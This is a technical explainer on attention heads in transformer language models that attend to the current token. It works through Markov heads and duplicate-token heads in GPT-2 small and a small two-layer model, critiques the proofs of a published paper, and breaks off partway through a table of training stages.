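# Attention heads that attend to the current token in pretrained language transformers

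## What it means for a head to attend to the current token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose attention heads carry information between positions in a text. When the network processes a word, a head can draw on the words before it. Researchers classify heads by where they attend. Many attend to the start of the text, others to the previous word or to earlier copies of the same word. Some put a large share of their attention on the current position, the one they are computing for, and so read information the network already holds there.

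These current-token heads appear in different kinds of models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists them among the heads of BERT, which predicts hidden words. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) count them in GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, which predict the next word. It is less clear what these heads do and why training produces them.

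### How a head computes its output

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector called its embedding. Many models add a second vector that marks the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for that position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so information in the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feedforward network (also called an MLP) that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

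Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the arithmetic of a single head. Let xᵢ be the vector that the head reads at position i. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kᵢ = xᵢW_K,  vᵢ = xᵢW_V

The query stands for a position as the receiver of information, the key for a position as a possible source, and the value is what a source hands over. To find out how much position i should take from position j, the head compares the query of one with the key of the other:

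score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)),  outputᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The last matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. In a left-to-right model, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. Without the mask, the model could read the next token during training instead of predicting it.

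Suppose a head is processing "sat" in the three tokens "the cat sat", and "sat" scores 4 with itself, 1 with "cat" and 0 with "the". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so "sat" gets about 94% of the attention, "cat" just under 5% and "the" just under 2%. If the values are (2, 0) for "sat", (0, 2) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "the", the weighted sum is (1.89, 0.11), which is very close to the value of "sat" alone.

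Scores of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages, because the differences between scores matter, not their absolute values. The current token's share also depends on the length of the text. If "sat" kept its score of 4 in a text with 999 other tokens, each with a score of 0, its share would fall to about 5%. To keep attending mostly to the current token in long texts, a head therefore has to score that token far above the others.

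The current token is the token at the position the head is computing for, which is "sat" in the example. In a table of the attention weights with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position, the entries αᵢᵢ, where a position attends to itself, form the attention diagonal. The first entry is always 1 because the mask blocks the first position from attending to any other. A current-token head has a large share of its attention on this diagonal.

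Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the four matrices act in pairs. The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product W_QW_Kᵀ, the query–key matrix, since the score equals xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ/√d. The value and output matrices likewise combine into the value–output matrix W_VW_O. The query–key matrix determines where a head attends, and the value–output matrix determines what it writes as a result. These two matrices can vary independently, so two heads with identical attention diagonals may have opposite effects on the model.

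### Two routes to the current position

A head can reach its own position by distance or by resemblance.

A head can pick out the current token by its distance, using only position information. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads in one-layer models, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. When position vectors follow sine and cosine waves, shifting by a fixed number of positions rotates them, so a query–key matrix that applies the right rotation selects that distance. Distance zero is the simplest case because it needs no rotation. Newer models often use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys themselves, and Gemma 7B has heads that attend to the current position this way.

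The route by resemblance uses what the vectors contain. Jurafsky and Martin introduce attention with a simplified version that has no learned matrices, in which the score is just the dot product of two token vectors. There the highest weight will probably fall on the token itself, because nothing resembles it more. *Bird-Eye Transformers for Text Generation Models* (2022) extends this expectation to real heads, but for real heads it is only a presumption. It holds when the query–key matrix is close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix: the score is then proportional to xᵢ · xⱼ, and among vectors of equal length none has a larger dot product with xᵢ than xᵢ itself. A negative multiple of the identity would give the current position the lowest score of all. Training has to produce the favourable kind of matrix, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained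 Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for it directly: their "Markov heads" are those whose query–key matrix has an all-positive diagonal, large relative to its other entries. (That diagonal belongs to a table of weights, and is a different thing from the attention diagonal.)

Repeated tokens help distinguish heads that find the current token by distance from heads that find it by resemblance. In "the cat saw the", a head at the second "the" that goes by distance is unaffected by the repetition. A head that goes purely by resemblance gives both copies of "the" the same score. If that score is 4 and the other two words score 0, each copy gets 49% of the attention. The distinction is less clear in practice because position vectors and earlier layers make the representations of the two copies somewhat different.

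Several other attention patterns lie close to this one, and the same head may show more than one of them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives compact definitions, which the text "the cat sat near the cat" can illustrate, with the head at the final "cat":

| Type | What it attends to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current-token head | its own position | the final "cat" |
| Previous-token head | the position just before | the second "the" |
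| Duplicate-token head | other occurrences of the current token | the first "cat" |
| Induction head | whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | "sat" |
| First-token attention, or attention sink | the first position, whatever the content | the first "the" |

### What "Markov-like" means

A first-order Markov model predicts the next step of a sequence from the present step alone. For text this is the bigram model, which Jurafsky and Martin write as an approximation:

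P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) ≈ P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

We can estimate a bigram probability by counting word pairs. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley, "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33, regardless of any earlier words. Textbooks call "I" the preceding word, wₙ₋₁, because they count from the word being predicted, wₙ. A transformer predicts wₙ at the position of wₙ₋₁, so wₙ₋₁ is the current token when it makes the prediction.

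Every transformer contains something like a bigram model. Elhage and colleagues first consider a network with no layers, which only embeds a token and converts the embedding into scores for the next one. If t is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the current token, W_E the table of embeddings and W_U the matrix that produces the scores, the output is tW_EW_U. The best such a network can do is approximate bigram statistics. Larger models also contain this direct path, which tends to represent pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

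Now add one layer with a single head, leave out the feedforward network and the normalisation, and let the head put all its attention on its own position. The scores for the next token become

tW_EW_U + tW_EW_VW_OW_U

Both terms depend only on t. The head adds a second table of bigram scores to the first, so the model is still a bigram model. The second table is restricted because everything in it has to pass through the head's value vector, which is narrower than the residual stream (64 numbers against 512 in the original transformer). If the model adds position vectors to its embeddings, the head's output also depends on the position, but still on no other token. If only 94% of the attention is on the diagonal, the other tokens slightly affect the output.

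This reasoning holds only for the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector that a head reads contains the output of earlier heads. Suppose a previous-token head in the first layer has copied information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". A second-layer head that attends only to "sat" then reads information about both words, and may well write something about "cat". Its attention pattern looks like a Markov model, but the information it passes on need not come from the current token.

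Whether a head reads the token's identity or the mixture that has built up at its position can affect a model's accuracy. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models in which some layers computed their values from the original token embedding instead of the residual stream. Doing this in the last four layers, with a learned scale, reduced the prediction error on unseen text from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, while reusing the first layer's values in all twelve layers raised it to 0.872. The deep layers in these models therefore did better with the token's identity alone than with the mixture. In a model of that design, a late head that put all its attention on the current position would be Markov in both the position and the content it reads, because its values would depend only on the current token.

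### Why read the current token again?

The residual stream already carries the current token's vector forward, and the feedforward network in the same layer can read and transform that vector. Attention is the only part of the layer that can bring in information from other positions, so a head that attends to its own position seems to leave that ability unused. *Bird-Eye Transformers* drew this conclusion in 2022 and proposed masking out the diagonal of the attention matrix, so that the attention on the current token would be shared among the earlier tokens instead.

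Bigram prediction does not obviously require such heads either. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for the smallest set of parameters that reproduces bigram predictions when all the others are zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram surprisals. The subnetworks are mainly in the first feedforward layer. In one that Chang and Bergen examined in detail, 17.9% of the parameters were in attention, with more in the value and output matrices than in the query and key matrices. These attention parameters could belong to heads that transform the current token, though Chang and Bergen also suggest that the parameters may only keep the subnetwork consistent with the rest of the model.

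The most direct evidence of redundancy comes from Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Zhai found relatively high attention on the diagonal, and outputs that closely resembled the current token's own value vector, more so in later layers. Zhai then trained models that subtract this direction from each head's output. With y for the weighted sum of values and v for the current token's value, the head passes on

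z = y − (y · v / |v|²) v

Average scores on eight standard tests rose by 0.26 points for the smallest model, 1.03 for the middle one and 1.36 for the largest, which had 2.7 billion parameters. Others have used the idea, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), whose model removes a learned fraction of the same component.

A transformer can evidently learn language without heads that write their own token's value back. The result is weaker evidence about what current-token heads do in ordinary models, because Zhai's models were trained under the new rule from the start and could have organized their computation differently. The subtraction also removes more than self-attention contributes, since other tokens' values partly point in the same direction. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) treats the "self message", αᵢᵢvᵢ, separately from what other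 positions contribute along vᵢ.

There are three candidate explanations for why ordinary models have such heads.

- **An extra transformation.** The head passes the current vector through its value–output matrix and so adds a changed version of it, which the residual stream alone would not supply.
- **A resting place.** The weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere, and its own position is one option.
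- **Matching of repeated tokens.** The head matches the current token against its other occurrences, and its own position matches as well.

The transformation may erase information. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose value–output matrices have large negative eigenvalues. Such a head reads a component of the token's vector and writes back its negative, which would free space in the residual stream for later layers. They suggested this possibility but did not test it.

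A head can rest its surplus attention on the current token, but the first token is the more usual place. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, describe heads with heavy first-token attention as dumping grounds for surplus attention. When they removed the eighth of heads in Gemma-3-4B with the most first-token attention, average accuracy fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Súkeník and colleagues explain why heads usually rest on the first token. If its value vector is near zero, a head attending to it writes almost nothing, whereas a head attending to the current token still writes a transformed copy of the current vector, which may do harm. Attending to the current token also requires larger weights. In their simplest case, with n tokens whose vectors are all orthogonal, the size of the query–key matrix, which training penalises, grows with √n for first-token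 attention and with n for current-token attention, a tenfold difference at 100 tokens. On this account, resting on the current token makes most sense where the copy is useful, but then it is hard to tell whether the head is resting or performing an extra transformation.

If matching explains why a head attends to the current token, that attention is a side effect, and the head's actual function is visible only in texts with repeated words. Such a head would look like a pure current-token head on any passage where no word occurs twice.

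### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure is the average attention each token gives itself (the diagonal of the attention matrix) over many texts. Súkeník and colleagues call a head diagonal if at least 40% of its attention is on the diagonal, and find that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B qualify. Short texts inflate the average, so it should be compared with a baseline. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions averages 29% on the diagonal for a text of ten tokens, but 2.4% for one of 256.

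Xu's selectivity score is the attention on the target divided by a baseline of 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. Xu assigns a head to the type with the highest score if that score exceeds 30. For the current token, k is 1, so with 256 tokens the 94% from the worked example would give a selectivity of about 239. But a score of 30 corresponds to a share of only 12%, so a head can count as a current-token head for Xu and still fall far short of the 40% threshold. Readers can compare counts from different studies only after checking the threshold and the length of the texts in each.

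Tests on the weights, such as that of Zhao and colleagues, need no text. They check whether a head's query–key matrix would favour the current token on a wide range of inputs, so they are good at detecting heads that attend to the current token by resemblance. They can miss a head that finds the current token by distance, and a head that passes may still attend elsewhere if the actual vectors in its layer are far from evenly spread.

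All three concern where a head attends. A head can put 94% of its attention on the current token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the value vector there is tiny. Researchers test whether the model depends on a head by removing the head's output and seeing what changes, which is called ablation.

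## GPT-2 small: three first-layer heads that match a token with itself

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and the queries and keys in each head have 64 numbers. Researchers number its layers and heads from zero, so head 0.5 is the sixth head of the first layer. Zhao and colleagues concluded from the weights of three heads in that layer, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10, that they put extreme attention on the current token, but researchers who watched the same heads process text concluded that they find repeated words.

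### The definition and the twelve heads

Write A for a head's query–key matrix, x for the vector at the receiving position and y for the vector at the source. The score before scaling is then

xAyᵀ = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

where the subscripts number the coordinates of the vectors. A diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ multiplies the same coordinate in both vectors, so a positive one raises the score when x and y agree in that coordinate. The other entries multiply different coordinates.

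Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-domain Pre-Trained Decision Transformers with Adaptive Attention*, an earlier version of the same paper, call A a Markov matrix if it meets two conditions:

- all its diagonal entries are positive;
- the mean absolute value of the diagonal entries, divided by the mean absolute value of the other entries, is greater than a threshold r.

A Markov head is a head whose query–key matrix is a Markov matrix. The threshold was 20 in 2024 and is 8 in the version published in 2025. The 12 heads of GPT-2 small's first layer have these values:

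| Head | Diagonal all positive? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | no | 3.91 |
| 0.1 | yes | 23.61 |
| 0.2 | no | 3.36 |
| 0.3 | yes | 7.63 |
| 0.4 | yes | 6.54 |
| 0.5 | yes | 29.67 |
| 0.6 | no | 1.87 |
| 0.7 | no | 2.41 |
| 0.8 | no | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | no | 15.37 |
| 0.10 | yes | 23.70 |
| 0.11 | no | 1.39 |

Only heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 meet both conditions, whether r is 8 or 20. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 have all-positive diagonals, but their ratios are below 8. Head 0.9's ratio meets the newer threshold, but its diagonal is not all positive.

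A matrix fails the diagonal condition if even one of its 768 diagonal entries is slightly negative. The ratio ignores signs, so a matrix whose diagonal entries were all large and negative would have a high ratio, although its head would tend to give the current token the lowest score. We cannot tell from the table whether head 0.9 has one negative entry or hundreds.

### What the theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know where a Markov head attends when the embeddings are new, because they reuse GPT-2 for control tasks in which the embedding layer starts out random. They therefore assume that every coordinate of every embedding is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Call its variance σ². The expected score between two tokens is then

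E[xAyᵀ] = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ E[xᵢyⱼ]

If the two tokens are different, x and y are independent, so E[xᵢyⱼ] = E[xᵢ]E[yⱼ] = 0 for every pair of coordinates and the whole sum is zero. If a token is compared with itself, y is the same vector as x. The terms with i ≠ j still vanish, because different coordinates are independent, but E[xᵢ²] is σ². Only the diagonal entries remain:

E[xAxᵀ] = σ²(A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A_dd) = σ² tr(A)

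The trace of a matrix, tr(A), is the sum of its diagonal entries. In a Markov matrix these entries are all positive, so the trace is positive and a token's expected score with itself is higher than with any other token. A table of expected scores for a whole text has σ² tr(A) everywhere on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is also a Markov matrix. This is Theorem 4.3 of the paper.

The proof is correct, but it uses very little of the definition, because a positive trace is enough. This check and the calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its definitions and standard results about random matrices. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 5 and −1 on the diagonal and 10 in the other two places fails both conditions. Its trace is still 4, so a token's expected score with itself is 4σ² and its expected score with any other token is zero. If a head's query and key weights were random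 and unrelated, the trace would be positive about half the time. The theorem therefore does not explain what distinguishes heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 from the other nine.

The trace is also less arbitrary than the signs of the individual diagonal entries. If we rotate all the embeddings and adjust A to match, every score and the trace stay the same, but the diagonal entries change and some may turn negative. Random normal embeddings have no preferred direction, so with them the choice of coordinates can determine whether a head meets the positive-diagonal condition, even though it has no effect on the head's attention. In GPT-2 the coordinates matter somewhat, because the model rescales each one separately before computing the head's scores.

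### From expected scores to actual scores

The score between two different tokens averages zero over many random draws, but in any particular text it is positive or negative. Let D be the average absolute score of the tokens in a text with themselves, and O the average absolute score between different tokens. According to the paper's Corollary 4.4, the probability that D/O is greater than r approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

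The proof uses Theorem 4.3 to conclude that E[D] > r·E[O], but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that scores between different tokens average zero, but O is an average of absolute values, which cannot cancel. For example, scores of −70 and 70 average zero, while their absolute values average 70. The corollary holds only for matrices that satisfy E[D] > r·E[O], and some Markov matrices do not.

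Consider a 64×64 matrix with 8 in every diagonal place and +1 or −1, chosen at random, everywhere else. (To pass at r = 8 the diagonal has to be a hair above 8, which changes nothing below.) With embeddings of variance 1, the expected score of a token with itself is the trace:

64 × 8 = 512

The score between two different tokens has a standard deviation equal to the Frobenius norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

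√(64 × 8² + 4,032 × 1²) = √8,128 ≈ 90

These scores are close to normally distributed, so their average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 72. The ratio of scores is therefore about 512/72, or roughly 7, although the ratio in the weights is 8. As texts get longer, D/O gets closer to 7, so it is less likely to exceed 8.

A head with this matrix would nevertheless attend almost entirely to the current token. After the usual division by √64, a token's score with itself averages 64 and its scores with other tokens have a standard deviation of about 11, so softmax gives the current token nearly all the weight. Multiplying every entry of the matrix by 0.01 would leave both ratios unchanged but reduce the average self-score to 0.64 and the standard deviation to 0.11. Because softmax depends on the differences between scores, which the ratios do not determine, the current token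 in a text of 64 tokens would then get about 3% of the attention, compared with 1.6% if the head spread it evenly.

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, keep the two things apart. They describe a head by

ξ = tr(W) / √tr(W²)  and  η = √tr(W²) / λ

where W is the query–key matrix multiplied by the covariance of the token vectors' random steps, and λ is the number by which the head divides its scores. When W is symmetric, √tr(W²) is its Frobenius norm, so ξ compares the trace with the norm, as in the example above, and η measures the overall size of the scores. The highest possible ξ is √d, which a positive multiple of the identity matrix reaches. A symmetric version of the 64×64 example would have a ξ of 5.7 out of a possible 8.

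In their model of a text, each token vector equals the previous one plus a random step, so tokens close together resemble each other. They calculate how likely each token is to influence training through the head. A large positive ξ makes late tokens, close to the position the head is computing for, more likely to have influence, while a negative ξ does the same for early tokens. As η grows, the influence concentrates on fewer tokens. The analysis assumes a symmetric matrix and replaces softmax with a piecewise linear function, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. It does support looking at the trace relative to the norm.

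### The threshold of 8

Zhao and colleagues justify their threshold with the formula r > ln(d − 1) + 1. This is the condition for one entry of size r to get more than half the weight in a softmax against d − 1 entries of size 1, because eʳ must exceed (d − 1)e. They take d to be 64, which gives a bound of 5.1, and choose a threshold of 8 to be safely above it.

But 64 is the length of the queries and keys, while the matrix W_QW_Kᵀ in the definition has 768 rows. With d = 768 the formula gives 7.6, so 8 is still just high enough. The assumption that the off-diagonal entries average 1 is a bigger problem. In the 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues put the average size of these entries at around 0.01. With entries that small, the same reasoning would require a ratio of more than 415, and no head in the table comes close.

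The formula also runs the softmax over the wrong things. A head never applies softmax to the coordinates of its query–key matrix. It applies softmax to the scores of the positions in a text, each of which adds up contributions from all the entries of the matrix. If the scores of the other tokens stay near zero, the current token gets more than half the attention in a text of n tokens when

σ² tr(A) / √64 > ln(n − 1)

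For 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, the right-hand side is 6.9. We can roughly estimate the left-hand side for head 0.1 or 0.10. If the off-diagonal entries average 0.01 and the ratio is 24, the diagonal entries average 0.24 and the trace is about 184. With σ² = 1, the scaled self-score is then 23, which leaves ample room for spread in the other scores. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, since 0.01 is only an order-of-magnitude figure and real inputs may have a different variance. Still, it suggests that Zhao and colleagues are right about what these heads do with random embeddings, even though their formula does not show it.

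### Similar query and key weights

The definition is easier to interpret if we split the query–key matrix back into W_Q and W_K. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a row of W_Q with the same row of W_K, and each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two rows with different indices. The trace is therefore the sum of the products of each weight in W_Q and its counterpart in W_K. It is large and positive when the two sets of weights are similar, meaning that the head computes similar query and key vectors for the same token.

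A head with random weights can pass both of Zhao's conditions at r = 8, without having learned anything about language, if W_K is an exact copy of W_Q. If each matrix has 768 rows of 64 independent normal weights with variance 1, a diagonal entry is a sum of 64 squares, which is always positive and averages 64. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of 64 products of independent weights, with a standard deviation of 8 and an average absolute value of about 6.4. The ratio of the two averages is about 10.

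If the corresponding weights are only correlated, for example at 0.7, the ratio falls to about 7, but every diagonal entry is almost certainly still positive. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 fit this pattern. If the weights are unrelated, the ratio is about 1 and half the diagonal entries are negative. Heads 0.6 and 0.11 are close to this. Passing the test therefore roughly means that W_Q resembles W_K.

Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 have ratios well above the 10 that identical random weights produce, so their weights must be uneven, with a minority of the entries accounting for much of the total. A higher ratio does not make attention proportionally sharper. Each head compares tokens using 64-dimensional queries and keys, so its query–key matrix has a rank of at most 64, and its trace is at most √64 = 8 times its Frobenius norm. With random normal embeddings, a token's expected score with itself is thus at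 most 8 standard deviations of its scores with other tokens, and E[D]/E[O] is at most about 10, however high the ratio in the weights. No head in GPT-2 small could therefore satisfy the inequality that Corollary 4.4 needs at a threshold of 20, and only heads near the limit can satisfy it at a threshold of 8.

### The same heads on text

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The paper identifies 26 heads that together produce most of this behavior. Three of them, 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads. At the second "John" they attend to the first "John", and later heads use the result to steer the model away from predicting that name.

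Wang and colleagues found them by replacing a head's contribution to a later head with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measuring how much worse the model did. To test whether the heads behave the same way outside the task, they used sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads in the model with the most attention from a token to its earlier copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out on these sequences, but on ordinary web text they found that it "attends strongly to the current token", and that it attends to the previous occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. These results for head 0.10 partly agree with those of researchers who studied its weights.

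The model depends on these heads for the task. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. The difference was 3.56 for the full model and about 3.1 when they kept the 26 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. When they also replaced the outputs of the three duplicate-token heads, it fell to 0.60. Restoring only head 0.1 raised it to 1.90, restoring only head 0.10 raised it to 1.66, and restoring only head 3.0 raised it to 1.05. By this measure, heads 0.1 and 0.10, which Zhao and colleagues later called Markov heads, each contribute more than head 3.0.

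They also tested what information these heads pass on. Some induction heads also detect the repeated name, so the intervention covered both kinds of head, replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences where the earlier copy was in a different place. This reduced performance at least 88% as much as intervening directly on the heads that receive the information. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of the direct intervention's effect. The receiving heads therefore depend mainly on the position of the earlier copy and very little on which name it is.

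The evidence for head 0.5 comes from a different method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable kind of input. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined ten features for head 0.5, and nine suggested a duplicate-token head, compared with eight of ten for head 3.0.

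Two further studies suggest that the matching is general. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) examines prompts in which GPT-2 small has to continue a sequence of numbers or similar items. Head 0.1 was important there too, but it had no particular effect on the members of the sequence, probably because it recognizes any repeated pattern in the prompt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses prompts in which both names occur twice, and heads 0.1 and 0.10 attended equally to the earlier copy of each. We should expect this of first-layer heads, which read only tokens and positions and have no information about which name is the subject. Head 3.0, three layers later, treated the two names differently when the researchers ran the circuit without the rest of the model.

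The three first-layer heads differ in how far back they attend. In the first layer, an attention score splits fairly cleanly into a part that depends on the source token and a part that depends on its position. For head 0.5, the positional part is nearly flat, so the head attends to copies anywhere in the text. For heads 0.1 and 0.10, it declines with distance, over about 50 tokens for head 0.10. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, while head 0.10 favours copies but spreads much of its attention over other tokens. That probably explains why head 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences, where each copy was 100 tokens back.

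The other first-layer heads help test the Markov-head definition, which requires both an all-positive diagonal and a high ratio. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 have all-positive diagonals and ratios of around 7, but they attend mainly to the last five or so tokens, which helps the model recognize common word combinations. Head 0.9 has a ratio of 15.37, but it takes a broad average over recent text. Neither condition is enough by itself to make a head match tokens, but the heads that meet both are exactly the three first-layer heads that researchers have described as duplicate-token heads. The definition therefore detects matching heads well in this layer, even though the arguments for it have weaknesses.

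Wang and colleagues wanted to multiply the query–key matrices of the duplicate-token heads by GPT-2's token embeddings, to see whether the result acts as a "collision detector", but ran out of time. Zhao and colleagues' table also partly fills this gap. They did not use the token embeddings either, but the table shows that the weights of heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 favour resemblance, which such a detector needs.

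### How repetition changes the pattern

Both descriptions of these heads can be correct because a head that goes by resemblance scores every copy of a token alike, including the one at its own position. Call that score s, and let everything else score zero. If the text has n tokens and m of them are copies, counting the current one, the share of attention on the current position is

eˢ / (m eˢ + n − m)

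With s = 10 and n = 256, a token that occurs only once gives 99% of its attention to its own position. With the same head weights, that share falls to just under 50% if the token occurs twice, and to about 8% if it occurs twelve times, as a common word like "the" may well do.

A matching head looks like a pure current-token head when its inputs don't repeat. The random embeddings in the theorem never do, and measurements of a robot's body in a control task rarely repeat exactly. In text, the head looks like a current-token head only at the first occurrence of each word and like a duplicate-token head afterwards, so its average attention to the current token depends on how repetitive the text is. When the positional part of the score declines with distance, as in heads 0.1 and 0.10, the current position scores higher than earlier copies, so these heads should keep more of their attention there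 than the formula suggests.

This also offers a reason why the location of the earlier copy matters so much more than its identity. In the first layer, the vector at position i is roughly the sum of a token embedding t and a position vector pᵢ. Write B for the head's value–output matrix. If the token has not occurred before and the head attends only to its own position, it writes

(t + pᵢ)B

If the same token also occurred at position j and the head divides its attention equally between the two, it writes

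(t + ½pᵢ + ½pⱼ)B

The part that depends on the token is the same in both cases, but the positional part now includes the location of the earlier copy. A later head can therefore use the positional part of the output to detect whether and where a word occurred before, provided B preserves that part. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the value–output matrices of these heads copy position vectors, but their experiments with swapped outputs fit this explanation well.

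On this account, heads 0.1 and 0.5 attend to the current token when they have nothing else to match, so they fit the matching explanation, in which the attention diagonal is a side effect. Head 0.10 is less clear-cut because it attends strongly to the current token on ordinary text and spreads part of its attention over words that do not match. It may do something useful with the current token besides detecting repeats, but we cannot tell from its attention pattern alone.

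### A head with a low diagonal

Head 1.5, in the second layer of GPT-2 small, attends to words of the same kind as the current one, but not to the current token or other copies of it. For example, it attends from "red" to "blue" and "green", from "cat" to "dog", and from "Monday" to "Friday". If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the first token.

The head does this based on how similar tokens are, as the duplicate-token heads do. Replacing the position vectors or the output of the first attention layer with their averages barely changed the pattern. The pattern depends on the token embedding and the output of the first feedforward layer, which can be used to compute the head's score for any pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Words from the same category score highly with each other, but each token scores low with itself. On average, the score is highest for pairs of tokens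 that are very similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part adds nothing to a vector's score with itself. The self-score therefore comes entirely from the symmetric part, which we can write in terms of its eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors pₖ:

xAxᵀ = Σₖ λₖ (x · pₖ)²

The squared terms are never negative, so the sign of each eigenvalue determines whether its direction raises or lowers the self-score. Of the 64 eigenvalues computed for head 1.5, 33 are negative.

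This can favour similar words over identical ones. Suppose the vector for "red" has a component of 2 in a direction that all colours share and a component of 1 in a direction specific to "red". The shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the specific one has an eigenvalue of −1, so "red" scores 2² − 1² = 3 with itself. "Blue" has the same colour component, but its own specific component lies in another direction, so "red" and "blue" score 2 × 2 = 4. "Cat" shares neither component with "red" and scores 0. From "red", the head therefore attends most to "blue", less to "red" itself and least to "cat".

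If the negative eigenvalues are responsible, shrinking them should bring back attention to the current token. In the example, changing the eigenvalue of −1 to 0 or +0.5 raises the self-score of "red" to 4 or 4.5, respectively, while the score with "blue" stays at 4. In the real weights of head 1.5, multiplying all the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 in turn steadily strengthens the diagonal of the head's score table, and words of the same category still match.

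This is also direct evidence for the trace argument, because the intervention raises the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. But the trace describes the average self-score over random vectors, and token embeddings lie mostly in certain directions. If those directions have negative eigenvalues, a head can give tokens low self-scores even when its trace is close to zero or positive. To predict what a head will do with text, we need the token embeddings as well as the query–key matrix.

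The same training on next-token prediction gave GPT-2 small both the three matching heads and head 1.5, which gives the current token a low score. It also left nine of the twelve first-layer heads without the Markov property. Zhao and colleagues attribute Markov heads to the next-token objective, arguing that a model has to concentrate on the current token to predict the next one. If the objective does favour heads that match a token with itself, it does so only for some heads. In GPT-2 small, the usefulness of detecting repeated words is at least as plausible a reason for the matching heads.

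## A two-layer model followed through training: how a current-token head forms

The finished weights of a model like GPT-2 small show what its heads can do, but to learn how training produced them, researchers need copies of the model saved along the way. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used such copies to follow all 16 heads of a very small language model. One of them, head 0:5, ended up attending almost entirely to the current token. (It has nothing to do with head 0.5 of GPT-2 small.)

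### The model and its stages

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, and it has about 3 million weights. It was trained to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code, for about 50,000 steps, each using 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. The position vectors enter only the queries and keys, a scheme known as Shortformer, so the values in the first layer contain no information about position. The output of a first-layer head that attends only to its own position therefore depends only on the current token.

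Earlier work on the same model had divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Steps (approximate) | What develops |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | n-grams and skip n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,500 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,500–50,000 | convergence |

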